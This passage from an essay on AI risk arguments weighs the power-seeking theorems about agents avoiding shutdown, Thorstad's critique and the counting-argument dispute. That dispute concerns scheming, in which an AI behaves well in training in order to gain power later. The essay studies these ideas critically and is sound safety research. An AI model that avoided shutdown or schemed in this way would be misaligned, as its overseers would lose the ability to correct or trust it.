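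Swapping the values of shutdown and one of the last two states gives (1, 0, 0, 2, 2, 0, 1, 3), and the agent then goes right. Swapping shutdown's value with that of a state on the left makes the agent go left. For an agent that maximises average reward, avoiding shutdown is strictly better in 1,210 of the full orbit's 1,680 members, shutdown is strictly better in 321, and the two tie in 149.

Thorstad calls such facts "motivationally inert". The agent acts on the values it has, and the other 1,679 members of the orbit play no part in its decision. They would matter if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them, making its willingness to shut down a matter of luck. But the theorems don't model how agents acquire their values, so they can't show that it could have.

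Thorstad uses the analogy of a person who can either help an old lady across the street or rob her, and who values these outcomes at 1 and −100. Reassigning the values produces someone who prefers robbery, but it doesn't follow that the person could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder, at −150 and −500, raises the share of reassignments that favour a crime from one half to three-quarters, but does very little to make the person more likely to commit one.

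The odds start at 1,210 to 321, or about 3.8 to 1, in favour of avoiding shutdown. Training cancels this advantage if it makes the average goal that favours shutdown 3.8 times as likely as the average goal that opposes it. With a million alternatives to shutdown, the factor might have to be about a million. Training may still be able to produce so large a factor, since the person in Thorstad's example shows that upbringing and character can outweigh any number of bad options.

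Krakovna and Kramár's theorem answers part of the objection because it counts only goals that fit the agent's behaviour in training, but it still treats those goals as equally likely. Tarsney defends symmetry as an expression of an observer's ignorance. That defence suits someone who knows nothing about how the agent got its goals, but developers and their critics usually know something about this.

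The real disagreement is about how much these agents would know about morality. Thorstad argues that a superintelligent agent would need far less than perfect moral learning to see that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity. As evidence that language models grasp such things, Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research, a scenario taken from Russell. The model refused and gave moral reasons.

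The answer is evidence that the model can recognise the problem, but a reply to a hypothetical question is weak evidence about what an agent would do. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which Sharadin also discusses, holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. If that is right, an agent could fully understand the moral objection and still not care. In the 2024 version of the critique, Thorstad separates understanding from motivation and accepts that someone might argue for such indifference, but objects that the theorems assume it.

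In that version, Thorstad also objects that the theorems don't account for the choices designers will actually make, which people need to consider to predict what will happen. He thinks the theorems show at most that designers should use some judgement. That conclusion is modest but not empty, because nothing about the layout of the eight-state environment makes an agent accept shutdown, so its designers have to get the values right.

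### Indifference between possible goals

A parallel dispute concerns the argument Turner criticised in 2024, which relies on deceptive goals outnumbering honest ones. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had discussed it in connection with scheming, in which an AI system behaves well in training in order to gain power later. Belrose and Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks never generalise. Their essay includes the addition example that Turner used.

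They also cite evidence that bad solutions are easy to find when one looks for them. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to fit their training data almost perfectly but do no better than chance on new examples. In one experiment, ordinary training passed close to many such solutions, which scored below 53 per cent on a task where guessing gives 50, but still ended at a network that scored 98.5 per cent. So training can avoid bad solutions even when they are nearby and numerous.

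Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome unless there is a reason to favour some. The principle seems to work for dice only because their makers design them to be fair. Someone who applied it to every orientation in which a die could come to rest would expect dice to land on their corners.

The philosopher Michael Huemer has proposed limiting the principle of indifference to variables that explain the others. On that view, indifference about an agent's goals could make sense if its goals explain its behaviour. Carlsmith describes such a picture, in which a system has a "goal slot" and a separate engine that pursues whatever the slot contains. The 2021 theorems fit this picture exactly, because reassigning the rewards changes what the agent aims for without changing its competence.

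Belrose and Pope doubt that training produces such systems. An engine that could serve any goal would have to retain a lot of information that is useless for its present task, and training a whole network for one task usually works better. They think a trained network is more likely to have many context-dependent habits, which people may or may not summarise as a goal. If so, swapping two rewards in training needn't swap two outcomes in behaviour, and the retargetability condition could fail. Their argument is weaker for systems trained to pursue many different goals on request, since those systems have a use for the extra information.

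Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that counting and simplicity are two ways of making the same argument. A description that leaves a system's goal open is shorter than one that specifies helpfulness, and it covers many possible goals. Following Evan Hubinger, Byrnes also denied that counting, done properly, predicts that networks will fail to generalise. Simple functions correspond to more settings of a network's parameters, so counting settings favours the functions that generalise.

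Another commenter pointed out that this kind of counting needs weights. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, almost every guess about its bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that the bias is close to 0.6. A defender of counting arguments replied that you multiply the number of possibilities by their relative probability. The two sides therefore accept the same formula for the odds but disagree about the weights.

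CoinRun provides some evidence about the weights. The agent that ran to the end of the level instead of to the coin learned to seek the coin once researchers moved the coin in just a couple of per cent of training episodes. Many stranger goals would also have fitted those episodes, but training didn't produce them. Byrnes replies that the CoinRun agent was incapable of scheming, whereas a capable schemer would give the right answers in training whatever its goal, so more varied training wouldn't necessarily expose it.

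In the discussion of the 2026 post, one commenter argued that friendly goals take up a tiny share of almost any reasonable space of possible minds, so the choice of space hardly matters. The post's author replied that of all the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, perhaps only a tiny fraction would give it legs, but evolution makes legs common. Nobody knows how hard it is to build a training process that does the same for goals compatible with human survival. The author still thought that counting provides some evidence, but that it deserves less weight the further the count is from how developers train AI systems.
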